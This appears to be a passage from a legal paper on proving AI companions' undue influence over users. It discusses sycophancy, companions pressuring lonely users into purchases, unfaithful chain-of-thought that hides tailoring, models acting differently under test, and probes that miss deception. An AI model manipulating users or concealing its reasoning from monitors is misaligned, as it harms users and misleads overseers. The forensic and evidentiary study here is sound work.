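OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows how a provider's product tests can become evidence against it. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

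OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a different version of a product, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

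Suppose someone had made a rash investment that weekend after ChatGPT praised the idea, and OpenAI had stood to gain from it. The good A/B results would be a poor rebuttal, because people will probably like a model that flatters them. The testers' doubts would help the claimant, because they would show that the company had some warning. In American federal courts, she generally could not use the withdrawal to prove negligence or a defect, because Rule of Evidence 407 excludes evidence of later repairs for that purpose. The rule does not exclude tests from before the release.

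To have an expert examine the withdrawn version, she would also need OpenAI to have kept it. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, when it was already at the centre of several lawsuits about self-harm and delusions.

A randomised test can sometimes say more about an individual than it first appears. Imagine that a bookseller had run Salvi and colleagues' experiment on its own customers and obtained the same figures. With the sales instruction, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, and without it 26.8 percent did. The share of those 61.2 percent who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book is at least

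(61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2 = 56 percent.

If the court treated the claimant as a typical customer, it would conclude that the instruction more likely than not changed her choice. American courts sometimes reason this way about toxic substances, inferring from a doubled risk that the exposure probably caused a particular person's illness.

A smaller effect would not be enough. A message that raised purchases from 10 to 12 percent could make a large company millions, but it would account for only about 17 percent of the purchases by people who saw it, assuming that it put nobody off. That would not show that the message probably influenced Anna. If her circumstances were unusual, the court would need evidence about people like her, whatever the size of the effect.

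### Replaying the conversation

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded conversation on the same model with one factor changed. It bears more directly on the individual claim than the other technical evidence because it starts from the user's own messages. Suppose Tomás suspects that his AI companion said it was fading because the provider had instructed it to sell upgrades. An expert restores the model, memory, settings and prompts from that night and stops the conversation just before the disputed reply. She has the model write the next reply 200 times with the sales instruction and 200 times without it. Reviewers who do not know which replies were written with the instruction judge whether each one pressures him to buy.

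Here are two possible results, both invented:

| | Pressure with the instruction | Pressure without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 62 of 200 (31%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 22 points | about 14 to 30 |
| Result B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 1 point | about −5 to 7 |

The interval is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the result. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n replies, it is approximately

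p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Result A is strong evidence that the instruction increased the pressure. If the disputed reply pressured Tomás, the instruction was probably the reason, because about 44 of the 62 pressuring replies (71 percent) would not have been expected without it.

Result B favors the provider, but it does not prove that the instruction had no effect, because the interval still includes an increase of 7 points, which would nearly double a rate of 9 percent. To narrow the interval to about 2 points either side, the expert would need roughly 1,650 replies of each kind. This is feasible because a model can write them cheaply, although somebody still has to judge them. The parties should agree in advance what difference would be too small to matter. Otherwise the provider can stop at 200 and present an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect.

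Result B also leaves the provider with a problem, because the companion pressured Tomás in about one reply in ten even without the instruction. The sales staff may have done nothing wrong, but the model's training may have caused that pressure. The expert could test this by substituting an earlier version of the model, or by removing the companion's memory of Tomás's brother. She could also change the signs that he was lonely and keep everything else the same, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users. Each comparison would show only whether the factor she changed contributed to the pressure.

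If another AI model judges the answers in an experiment, the parties should also check its judgments against human ones. In the DarkBench study, a Gemini model rated Gemini models' answers as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

### What a replay cannot reproduce

The main limitation of a replay is that it cannot show how Tomás would have answered without the sales instruction, or whether he would still have bought the upgrades. The expert can find out what the companion would have said next, which may show that the instruction caused the pressure. Linking the pressure to the purchases requires other evidence, such as the timing of his payments. Under the English approach, Tomás would not have to prove that he would otherwise have refused, so this limitation matters less there than under the American definition.

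If an expert tried to fill the gap by having another model play Tomás, the result would be weak evidence. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated dialogues than in those with real people, probably because the simulated people behaved differently. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulation of AI shopping agents, includes a similar warning that a loss to an invented customer is not a measured loss to a real one. In that simulation, an explicit instruction to leave out an important feature of a rival product did harm, while a mild commercial incentive had no effect.

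A replay may also understate the effect of an instruction that was active for a long time. If the provider had told the companion to sell upgrades throughout the 14 months, the instruction had already shaped its earlier conversations with Tomás. Removing the instruction only before the last reply leaves the companion's earlier hints and Tomás's growing attachment in the transcript, and both may make pressure more likely even in the 200 replies generated without it. The expert could start again from the first month, but Tomás's recorded messages would soon stop making sense as answers to the companion's new replies.

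The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about one moment in one conversation. They don't apply to other users, and testing a different moment might give a different result. A neutral expert should choose several moments beforehand, including the messages just before each large payment, and report all the results, so that the provider can't test 30 moments and show the court only the most favorable one. Some questions about why the model wrote what it did will remain, and an expert might try to answer them by examining the model's internal computations.

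### A judge's checklist

A judge who has to weigh a provider's rebuttal could ask these questions:

- Does the provider only have to produce some evidence, or does it have to convince the court?
- Does the evidence concern the user's freedom or only the provider's conduct? Where the presumption is a precaution against abuse, good conduct may not be enough.
- Did anyone independent advise the user before she paid, and did that person know the amount, the relationship and the provider's interest?
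- Could the companion talk the user out of a safeguard, for example by persuading her to raise her spending limit?
- Would a manipulative provider have had the same warning, policy or test score? If so, it deserves little weight.
- Did the experts test the product as the user had it, with its prompts, memory and sales instructions, or only the underlying model?
- Are there separate results for people like the user, and enough of them to reveal a serious problem?
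- Has the provider disclosed all its relevant tests, including those it abandoned and the doubts of its own staff?
- If there was a replay, who chose the moment and the factor to change, did the people judging the replies know which version they were reading, and how large an effect does the interval still allow?
- How much did the user lose? As Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge*, a greater disadvantage calls for a more convincing explanation.

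## What interpretability and model reasoning can prove

If the expert deleted Tomás's brother from the companion's memory and the pressure fell, she would know that the memory mattered, but not whether the model had been treating Tomás as vulnerable or merely continuing a sad conversation. She could use interpretability methods to look for that difference inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Someone with access to the model can record these numbers, try to work out what they represent, and change them.

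A court might ask whether the model represented Tomás as lonely or easily led, whether it was pursuing a longer conversation or a sale, and whether that representation or goal caused the message about fading. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model can represent something without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

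A model's activations can't by themselves show that the company had the intent fraud requires, because the model may represent a user as vulnerable without any employee knowing. They would become evidence about the company's intent only if staff had seen this representation and released the model anyway.

### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for loneliness, an expert collects conversations with lonely users and with other users, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at one layer. She then finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

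score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is one activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If a new conversation scores above a chosen threshold, the probe classifies the user as lonely. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to tell true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy.

A probe finds only a correlation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), some earlier truth probes failed on simple negations, which suggests they had detected something that merely accompanied truth in their training examples. A loneliness probe might similarly detect late-night conversations rather than loneliness itself.

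Feature analysis uses a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from many thousands, without starting from a label. The expert reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "bereavement". This can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but the name is her interpretation, and the evidence is still correlational. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which these features did not consistently outperform simple probes as detectors.

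The expert can test causation by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations while it writes, or removing one, and comparing the replies. If the replies change although the conversation is the same, the pattern can affect them. Removing a pattern that was present is closer to the legal question than adding one, because adding a pattern strongly enough can produce behaviour that would never have occurred otherwise.

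In circuit tracing, the expert tries to follow the whole route from the input to a particular word. She replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the word. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about causes, which she tests by suppressing the features in the original model. The approximation always leaves some of the computation unexplained, and tracing even one sentence takes a lot of work, so nobody could trace 14 months of conversation this way.

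### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, which Anthropic published in 2025, is a good example because it covers sycophancy and combines reading activations with steering. The researchers started with a written description of a trait.

A language model turned the description into opposing instructions, some telling the model under study to flatter people and others telling it to be candid, and wrote questions likely to bring out the difference. The researchers put the same questions to the model under both kinds of instruction, averaged its activations over each set of replies, and subtracted:

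v = average activations when flattering − average activations when candid

The vector v is a direction in the space of possible activations. The sycophancy reading for a new set of activations is how far the set lies in that direction.

Adding v made two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more sycophantic, so the direction affected behaviour. Readings taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, correlated with how strongly the reply would show the trait. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.83 for the three main traits, which were sycophancy, evil and hallucination. The researchers could also use the vectors to detect personality changes caused by further training. When they applied the method to real conversations, some requests for romantic role-play had high sycophancy readings, which may be relevant to AI companions.

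But most of that correlation came from differences between types of instruction, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. The method may so detect an instruction to flatter a user but miss a gradual drift towards flattery. It also requires someone to name the trait in advance. Another AI model scored how strongly the replies showed the trait. Sycophancy also differs from manipulation. An AI companion that makes a user feel guilty by saying it is frightened isn't flattering them, so an expert would have to build and test a separate vector for appeals to guilt.

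*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that off-the-shelf persona vectors worked about as well as steering aimed specifically at sycophancy. If several directions can change the same behaviour, successfully steering with one of them proves only that it can cause the behaviour, not that it did so on the night Tomás's companion told him it was fading.

### How a model represents its user

The most relevant recent work is *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three small open models real conversations and asked them multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including education, gender and trust in AI. They then trained a vector of 128 numbers to make a second copy of the model give the same answers without seeing the conversation. They could read the vector to find out how the model represented the user,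 or edit it to change that representation.

Editing what Llama-3.1-8B had inferred about a user changed 78 percent of its answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for a random change of the same size. In one example, changing a user's inferred income from middle to low made the model's travel recommendations cheaper. Changing the user's inferred intent altered whether the model refused the same harmful request.

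An expert could use this method to lower the companion's estimate of how much Tomás trusts AI and see whether the companion then pressures him less. But in Llama, the edits also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time on average, so something other than the lower trust estimate might cause a drop in pressure.

Holmov and colleagues also found that a probe that does very well in testing can do badly in use. They trained one on prompts in which users stated their attributes in a scripted sentence. It scored 0.99 out of a possible 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.43 on natural conversations.

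Even a good score may add little to the transcript. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is what simple information such as the user's wording already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that anyone could predict from the full input:

share of the available improvement = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A probe might predict 60 percent of the variation in users' loneliness when the highest achievable figure is 80 percent. If a simple analysis of their words predicts 55 percent, the probe achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement over that analysis. If the analysis predicts only 10 percent, the probe achieves about 71 percent of the possible improvement. Garg re-examined the evidence from four influential probing studies that models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and users' demographics. Some of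 the claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained the results behind others. Tomás told his companion about his brother, so the court would learn nothing new from a probe that detects grief. Evidence that the model had inferred something he never mentioned would be more useful.

### Looking for deception or a sales motive

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. That is encouraging for claimants, but an AI companion may plead with users without anything in its activations that resembles lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved with equal hostility and found that probes could miss the one whose rationalisations showed no internal conflict. Probes might also miss a companion that learned to plead because users stayed longer, since training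 never required it to weigh the plea against the truth.

A probe for sales motives needs labelled examples. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) offers a usable definition of commercial manipulation for labelling them, which includes presenting the developer's affiliated products as neutral advice and using an unattractive option to make another look better. Ruth's advisor may have done the first. But a probe built from these labels might only detect product names. The model may also have no sales motive, because it can recommend one fund habitually without representing a sale as its goal.

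### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log containing "he is lonely, so mention fading" would be strong evidence against the provider in court. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning or none of it, so the provider should save the full reasoning with the rest of the conversation. How much a court can learn from the reasoning depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

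Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the model acknowledged a hint that changed its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer, so a judge should not treat detail as a sign of candour. When training rewarded models for exploiting the hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

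Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Across all 12, the rate was 53.9 percent for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. These rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

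A companion usually gets information about its user, often from stored notes, rather than a hint about the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this situation. It gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, some in the user's message and some through a tool that retrieved emails or notes. It then checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

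Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The share of answers with undisclosed tailoring is

share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that disclose it).

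If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning discloses this in 40 percent of them, then 30 percent of all answers are tailored without the reasoning showing it. So a companion that retrieves the story of Tomás's brother from its notes could use the story without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated this finding across eleven models, using hints that required a calculation. If Ruth's advisor had to work out which of several funds paid the highest commission, the calculation would probably appear in its reasoning. But a model can tell a lonely man that it is frightened without calculating anything, so its reasoning may not show why it did so. Some reasoning may not affect the answer at all, because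 models can keep writing long after they have settled on one, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes.

Written reasoning should therefore count for more against a provider than in its favour. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly concludes from Anthropic's study that monitoring reasoning can flag undesired behaviour but can't rule it out. Even a sentence that seems incriminating needs checking. The expert could delete it, have the model continue from there, and see whether the reply changes.

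### Asking the model to explain itself later

A provider might ask the companion why it told Tomás it was fading. The answer would be weak evidence, because the model would write it from the transcript, much as a stranger could. Its activations from that night no longer exist unless somebody saved them. The provider could also have changed the system prompt or trained the model to deny manipulating people.

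*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that models can report on their own internal states. In one kind of test, researchers alter a model's activations and ask it whether anything has happened. A model could pass just by detecting that something is odd, so the paper added a harder version, which models failed. In that version, the model had to say whether the researchers had altered its activations or only the text.

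American law does not clearly keep such explanations out of court. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no rule directly prevents an ordinary witness from repeating what ChatGPT concluded. He would extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. That rule generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them as true. The extension would work well here because the provider could not easily rely on the companion's later denial, but Tomás could still prove that the companion told him it was fading, since he does not claim that it really was.

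### Why a flag may be wrong

Suppose a provider has a probe for manipulation that flags 90 percent of manipulative conversations (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of the others (its false alarm rate). If 1 percent of conversations are manipulative, 100,000 conversations include 1,000 manipulative ones, of which the probe flags 900. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 others. The share of flags that are correct is

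900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) = 15 percent.

A flag on a randomly chosen conversation is therefore probably a false alarm, although the probe sounds accurate. Tomás's conversation is not a random one, however. If the timing and size of his payments already suggested a 30 percent chance of manipulation, a flag would raise it to

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 89 percent.

This assumes the error rates are the same for suspicious conversations as for ordinary ones. If the probe actually reacts to sadness, it will raise false alarms on the kind of conversation that ends up in court, and the true figure will be much lower.

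The provider faces the opposite problem if the probe does not flag the conversation. What that result is worth depends on the miss rate, the share of manipulative conversations that the probe fails to flag. With the same starting chance of 30 percent and the same false alarm rate, the results are:

| Miss rate | Chance of manipulation after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 30% |

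In the last row, the probe flags manipulative and honest conversations equally often, so a clean result does not change the probability that a conversation was manipulative. A provider that does not know its probe's miss rate cannot tell the court which row applies.

To measure the miss rate, an expert needs conversations she already knows are manipulative. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies the same principle to tests of what models can report about themselves. A negative result in such a test is informative only if there was a signal and the method could have detected it. The researchers checked that a probe could detect the change they had made to a model's activations, and it did so with 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also tried the full procedure on a model they had trained to report such changes.

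The expert in Tomás's case could instruct the companion to write manipulative replies and count how many the probe misses. She would need many replies, because if the probe missed 5 of 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. Manipulative replies written on instruction may also be easier to detect than those the companion writes without being told to.

### Getting the evidence into court

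Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already governs expert testimony in American federal courts, including testimony about a probe. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges can consider a method's known error rate, and for a probe they should require both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, measured on users like the claimant.

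The expert should also validate the method on the system the claimant used. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) discusses companies that steer a model for commercial reasons while it is running, without telling users. An expert who examined only the standard version of the model would miss this steering. A record that the provider had steered its companion towards flattery would be better evidence of the provider's intent than anything the expert could find in the activations.

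Access is probably the greatest obstacle. Tomás cannot see the model's activations, and neither can his provider if it rents a closed model from another company. If only the developer's experts can run the probe, they choose the training examples, the layer and the threshold. A court could give the claimant's expert enough time on the developer's computers to run her own tests, under a confidentiality order.

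A proposed Rule 707 would deal with AI output that a party offers without an expert. It is not in force and may never be. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that public comments on the 2025 draft were mixed and that most commenters found its term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, limited the draft to artificial intelligence and required notice to the other side. Under the new version, a party would also ordinarily need an expert to get the output admitted. The committee decided not to publish this version for comment yet.

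That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

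The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide for judges. Under it, they would consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should usually find the process unreliable, but validation studies that establish a low error rate can overcome this. A probe might therefore be admissible even though nobody fully understands the model it is used on.

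Rule 707 would probably not affect Tomás's transcript, because he offers the companion's messages as the conduct he is complaining about, not as expert opinion. The rule would matter if the provider submitted another AI's assessment that the conversation was harmless and called no expert to defend that assessment.

### Where these methods help now

For most disputes, replaying the conversation is cheaper than interpretability work and easier for a judge to follow. If the suspected cause is a sales instruction or a stored memory, the expert can delete it, rerun the conversation several times, and count how many replies still pressure the user.

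Some causes can't be deleted from the text. Tomás's loneliness runs through 14 months of messages, and rewriting them all would produce a different conversation. An expert could instead leave the messages unchanged and suppress the model's representation of him as lonely. If the share of pressuring replies then fell from 9 percent to 2 percent, and suppressing a random direction of the same size made no difference, she would have good evidence that the companion pressured him partly because it represented him as lonely. She would still have to check that her edit had not changed something else, as the edits by Holmov and colleagues did, and the result would not show why Tomás paid.

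Interpretability can also help check a provider's audits. If a model's activations differ between tests and real use, as Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5, an expert could suppress that difference and rerun the audit. If the model behaved worse the second time, that would be a good reason to discount the original score.

A judge could reasonably use an internal result to explain or strengthen what the replies already show. If the two conflict, the replies deserve more weight because they reached Tomás. If the transcript shows the companion pleading with him, the provider should not be able to rebut the presumption with a clean probe result.

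## Choosing how far to shift the burden, and how developers would respond

The more of the burden the law shifts, the stronger a provider's rebuttal must be. The mildest rule leaves the burden of proof with the user but makes the provider hand over its records, and lets the court draw an adverse inference if the provider refuses. A stricter rule shifts the burden of production, so the provider must bring some evidence that the user decided freely. A still stricter rule also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the provider must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The strictest rule, which California applies to carers, makes the provider prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

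Suppose Anna has proved that she depended on her companion and that her £6,000 of spending calls for explanation. The table shows who would win, again assuming that clear and convincing evidence means 75 percent.

| What the court has | Disclosure and adverse inference | Production shifts | Persuasion shifts | Clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider withholds records it has | Anna, probably | Anna | Anna | Anna |
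| No records exist, and an employee testifies that company policy forbids manipulation | Provider, probably | Provider, probably | Anna | Anna |
| Full records, and the court is evenly divided | Provider | Provider | Anna | Anna |
| Full records, and a free decision is 65% likely | Provider | Provider | Provider | Anna |
| Full records, and a free decision is 90% likely | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |

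A disclosure rule would at least spare Anna from having to justify discovery before she has seen any documents. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), that requirement often ends claims about AI before trial. But she would then have to interpret the records. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of the independent experts who test AI systems used to work for the large developers and depend on them for access, so claimants may struggle to find one willing to testify.

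Shifting only the burden of production does little when the evidence is thin, because one employee's general account may be enough to end the presumption. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) considers the same choice for a presumption that a model's training data was tainted by copyright infringement. A mild version would shift the burden of production to the developer, and a stronger one would also shift the burden of persuasion. The paper supports the stronger version with an analogy to patented manufacturing processes. Outsiders can't see how a factory made a product, so Congress shifted the burden of persuasion to the manufacturer, provided the patent holder shows a substantial likelihood of infringement and has made a reasonable effort to identify the manufacturer's process.

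That is a good precedent for Anna on secrecy, but it is weaker in that a manufacturer knows how it makes its product, while an AI provider may honestly not know why its companion pleaded with her.

### The economics of the burden of proof

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof, by which they mean the burden of production, as a way to save money. In their model both parties know what the evidence shows, and either can present it at a cost. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, since otherwise they would be paying to lose. The other party presents nothing, because doing so would either be unnecessary or do no good. On average, then, the user's burden costs the chance that she is right multiplied by her cost of proving it, and the provider's burden costs the chance that it is right multiplied by its own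 cost. The user should bear the burden if

p × (user's cost) < (1 − p) × (provider's cost),

where p is the chance that the provider manipulated her. Say p is 30 percent, and proof would cost the user $150,000 and the provider $30,000. The burden then costs $45,000 per case if it falls on the user and $21,000 if it falls on the provider, so the provider should bear it. At that value of p, this remains true as long as proof costs the user more than about 2.3 times what it costs the provider.

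Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain why claimants usually bear the burden. In their example, proof costs the claimant 50 percent more than it costs the defendant, and 90 percent of people obey the law. On those numbers, the burden should shift only if the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely after wrongdoing as without it. A sudden, unaffordable payment to an AI companion might meet that test, but an ordinary subscription renewal would not.

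The model also implies that if a defendant has a completely reliable recording and does not produce it, the court can conclude that the recording would have hurt the defendant's case, whatever the standard of proof. This works only if the court knows that the recording exists, so the court can infer nothing when a provider fails to produce logs it never kept.

The model's assumption that conclusive evidence already exists is a serious limitation here, because an AI provider decides whether that evidence will exist. Under the model's assumptions, the burden of proof does not change how carefully people behave as long as the legal standard of care is efficient.

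Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, starts from behaviour instead and concludes that a dispute about one party's conduct does most to improve that conduct when the other party bears the burden of proof. Here the other party would be the user, which is awkward for supporters of the presumption. The conclusion is a good reason not to assume that a heavier burden always makes companies behave better, but it seems less persuasive where users can't get enough evidence to bring a dispute.

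Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should be before a defendant has to pay, which is more relevant to choosing between the two strictest rules. Making liability easier deters some harmful acts but also discourages some good ones. Kaplow compares this to medicine, where nobody would recommend surgery just because a disease was more than 50 percent likely. A doctor would also consider how much the operation would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one. By the same reasoning, making it a little easier for users to win is worthwhile if

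(harmful acts deterred × net harm of each) > (good acts discouraged × net benefit of each).

Suppose a lower standard would prevent 1,000 manipulative sales that each do $2,000 of net harm, but would also deprive 3,000 people of a companion that each values at $500 a year. The change would do $2 million of good and $1.5 million of harm. If 5,000 people lost their companions, the harm would be $2.5 million and would outweigh the good.

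Kaplow concludes that liability should require very strong evidence where it would discourage a lot of valuable activity and the harm is small and hard to deter, and weaker evidence in the opposite case. This suggests a low standard of proof for claims that a companion begged a departing user to stay and pay, because hardly anyone benefits from that behaviour. A claim based on warmth alone should need strong evidence, because many people benefit from a companion that is warm and remembers them. But setting standards this way requires data that nobody has, a problem Kaplow acknowledges about the law generally.

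### Would a provider keep logs?

The burden of proof can change whether keeping records saves a provider money. In a hypothetical example, a provider faces 50 claims a year and pays $200,000 for each one it loses. Keeping full logs costs $2 million a year.

| Who bears the burden | Chance of losing without logs | Chance of losing with logs | Yearly payments without logs | Yearly payments with logs | Effect of logging after its $2 million cost |
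|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10% | 20% | $1 million | $2 million | Costs $3 million |
| Provider | 60% | 15% | $6 million | $1.5 million | Saves $2.5 million |

If the user bears the burden, logs mostly help her, so the provider would be paying $2 million to lose another $1 million. If the provider bears it, logs save $4.5 million before their own cost. The provider should keep logs if

claims × payment per claim × reduction in the chance of losing > cost of logging.

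This assumes that logging does not change the number of claims or the legal fees, that nobody settles, and that the law does not otherwise require logs. With the burden on the provider, the result reverses if there are 22 claims or fewer, if each costs less than about $89,000, or if the provider has more than a 40 percent chance of losing with logs. A provider whose companion often manipulated people would therefore have the least reason to keep logs, though it would have the most to gain by changing the companion.

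The size of the payment strongly affects whether a provider would keep logs. Anna and Tomás each want back roughly 6,000 pounds or euros. If a lost claim cost the provider only $6,000, logging would pay for itself only at about 741 claims a year. So if the only remedy is a refund, shifting the burden may not lead providers to keep records unless many users sue or the loser also pays legal fees.

A milder rule could have much the same effect. Suppose the user keeps the burden, but the law requires logs, and a provider without them faces an adverse inference that raises its chance of losing from 10 to 50 percent. It would pay $5 million on average without logs and $4 million with them, including the cost of logging. Parisi and Frezza discuss more generally which presumptions suit an age of black boxes, GPS trackers and certified data storage. For AI companions, the example suggests the law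 should settle who must keep records before it decides who bears the burden of persuasion.

### Research on liability for AI

Economists who study AI liability have focused mostly on mistakes. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model a professional who uses an AI system that may give false answers. The developer can invest in accuracy, and the professional can spend resources checking the answer. They find that the professional should be liable only if liability makes him check. Otherwise the developer should be liable, because that makes it invest in accuracy.

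Some users of AI advisors can realistically check what they are told. Ruth, for example, could have compared the two funds' charges. But Tomás had no way to check whether his companion was really fading, so leaving him with the loss would not have made anyone more careful.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study how to divide liability for an advice-giving algorithm that people rely on too readily. They find that the developer may invest too little or too much in accuracy, so a heavier burden on the provider does not necessarily improve even the quality of advice. Neither model covers a provider that profits from bad advice, which is the situation the presumption is meant to address.

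It may also matter less than it seems whether the law puts the burden on the model's developer or on the company that runs the app. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable for accidents raises the fees it charges app companies but doesn't change anyone's profits or investment in safety.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI fits traditional liability rules better than many scholars assume. That counts against creating a special burden of proof for AI, but much less against extending the presumption of undue influence, which is itself a traditional rule.

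### What insurers would cover

Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* finds that ordinary business policies typically do not cover mental or emotional harm and exclude intentional misconduct. Insurers are also reducing coverage further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses will in effect be unable to do what they cannot insure.

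The withdrawal could push developers to make their products safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that insurers' worries about cyberattacks in the 2010s led to precautions such as multi-factor authentication becoming standard. An insurer might similarly refuse to cover a companion app that had no spending limits or logs.

However, insurance would probably protect providers less against undue influence claims than against injury claims. American courts often hold that a policy does not cover a company's return of money it was never entitled to keep. A provider could insure its legal fees but might have to pay Tomás's refund itself, which would give it a good reason to avoid taking the money improperly.

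### How providers would respond

No provider has faced this presumption, so we can only predict its effects. The cheapest response would be to avoid dealings that the provider would have to explain. Anna's provider could limit what a user can spend in a month, and Ruth's could stop recommending its sister company's fund. The best argument for a presumption that depends on the provider's gain is that the provider can escape it by giving up the gain. But a provider might also look for income that attracts less suspicion, such as higher subscriptions for everyone or more advertising.

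Scholars disagree about how liability would affect safety testing. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if courts consider evidence of how a developer designed its system, developers will have a strong financial reason to build in safety measures that others can audit. Ramakrishnan worries that liability could discourage testing, because a company that investigates a risk creates evidence that it knew about it, which can expose the company to punitive damages.

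Shifting the burden of persuasion would remove part of that problem, since a provider that knew nothing about its companion could no longer rely on the user's lack of proof. The provider would still have reason to avoid any test it expected to fail. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that harmed someone and had not tried to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators.

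Interpretability research would probably get more funding, because providers would want to show that a model was not exploiting a user's loneliness. Better tools would help honest providers do this. But providers would also be tempted to fund probes that rarely find anything, since these would help their defense more than accurate probes would if courts didn't ask for the miss rate.

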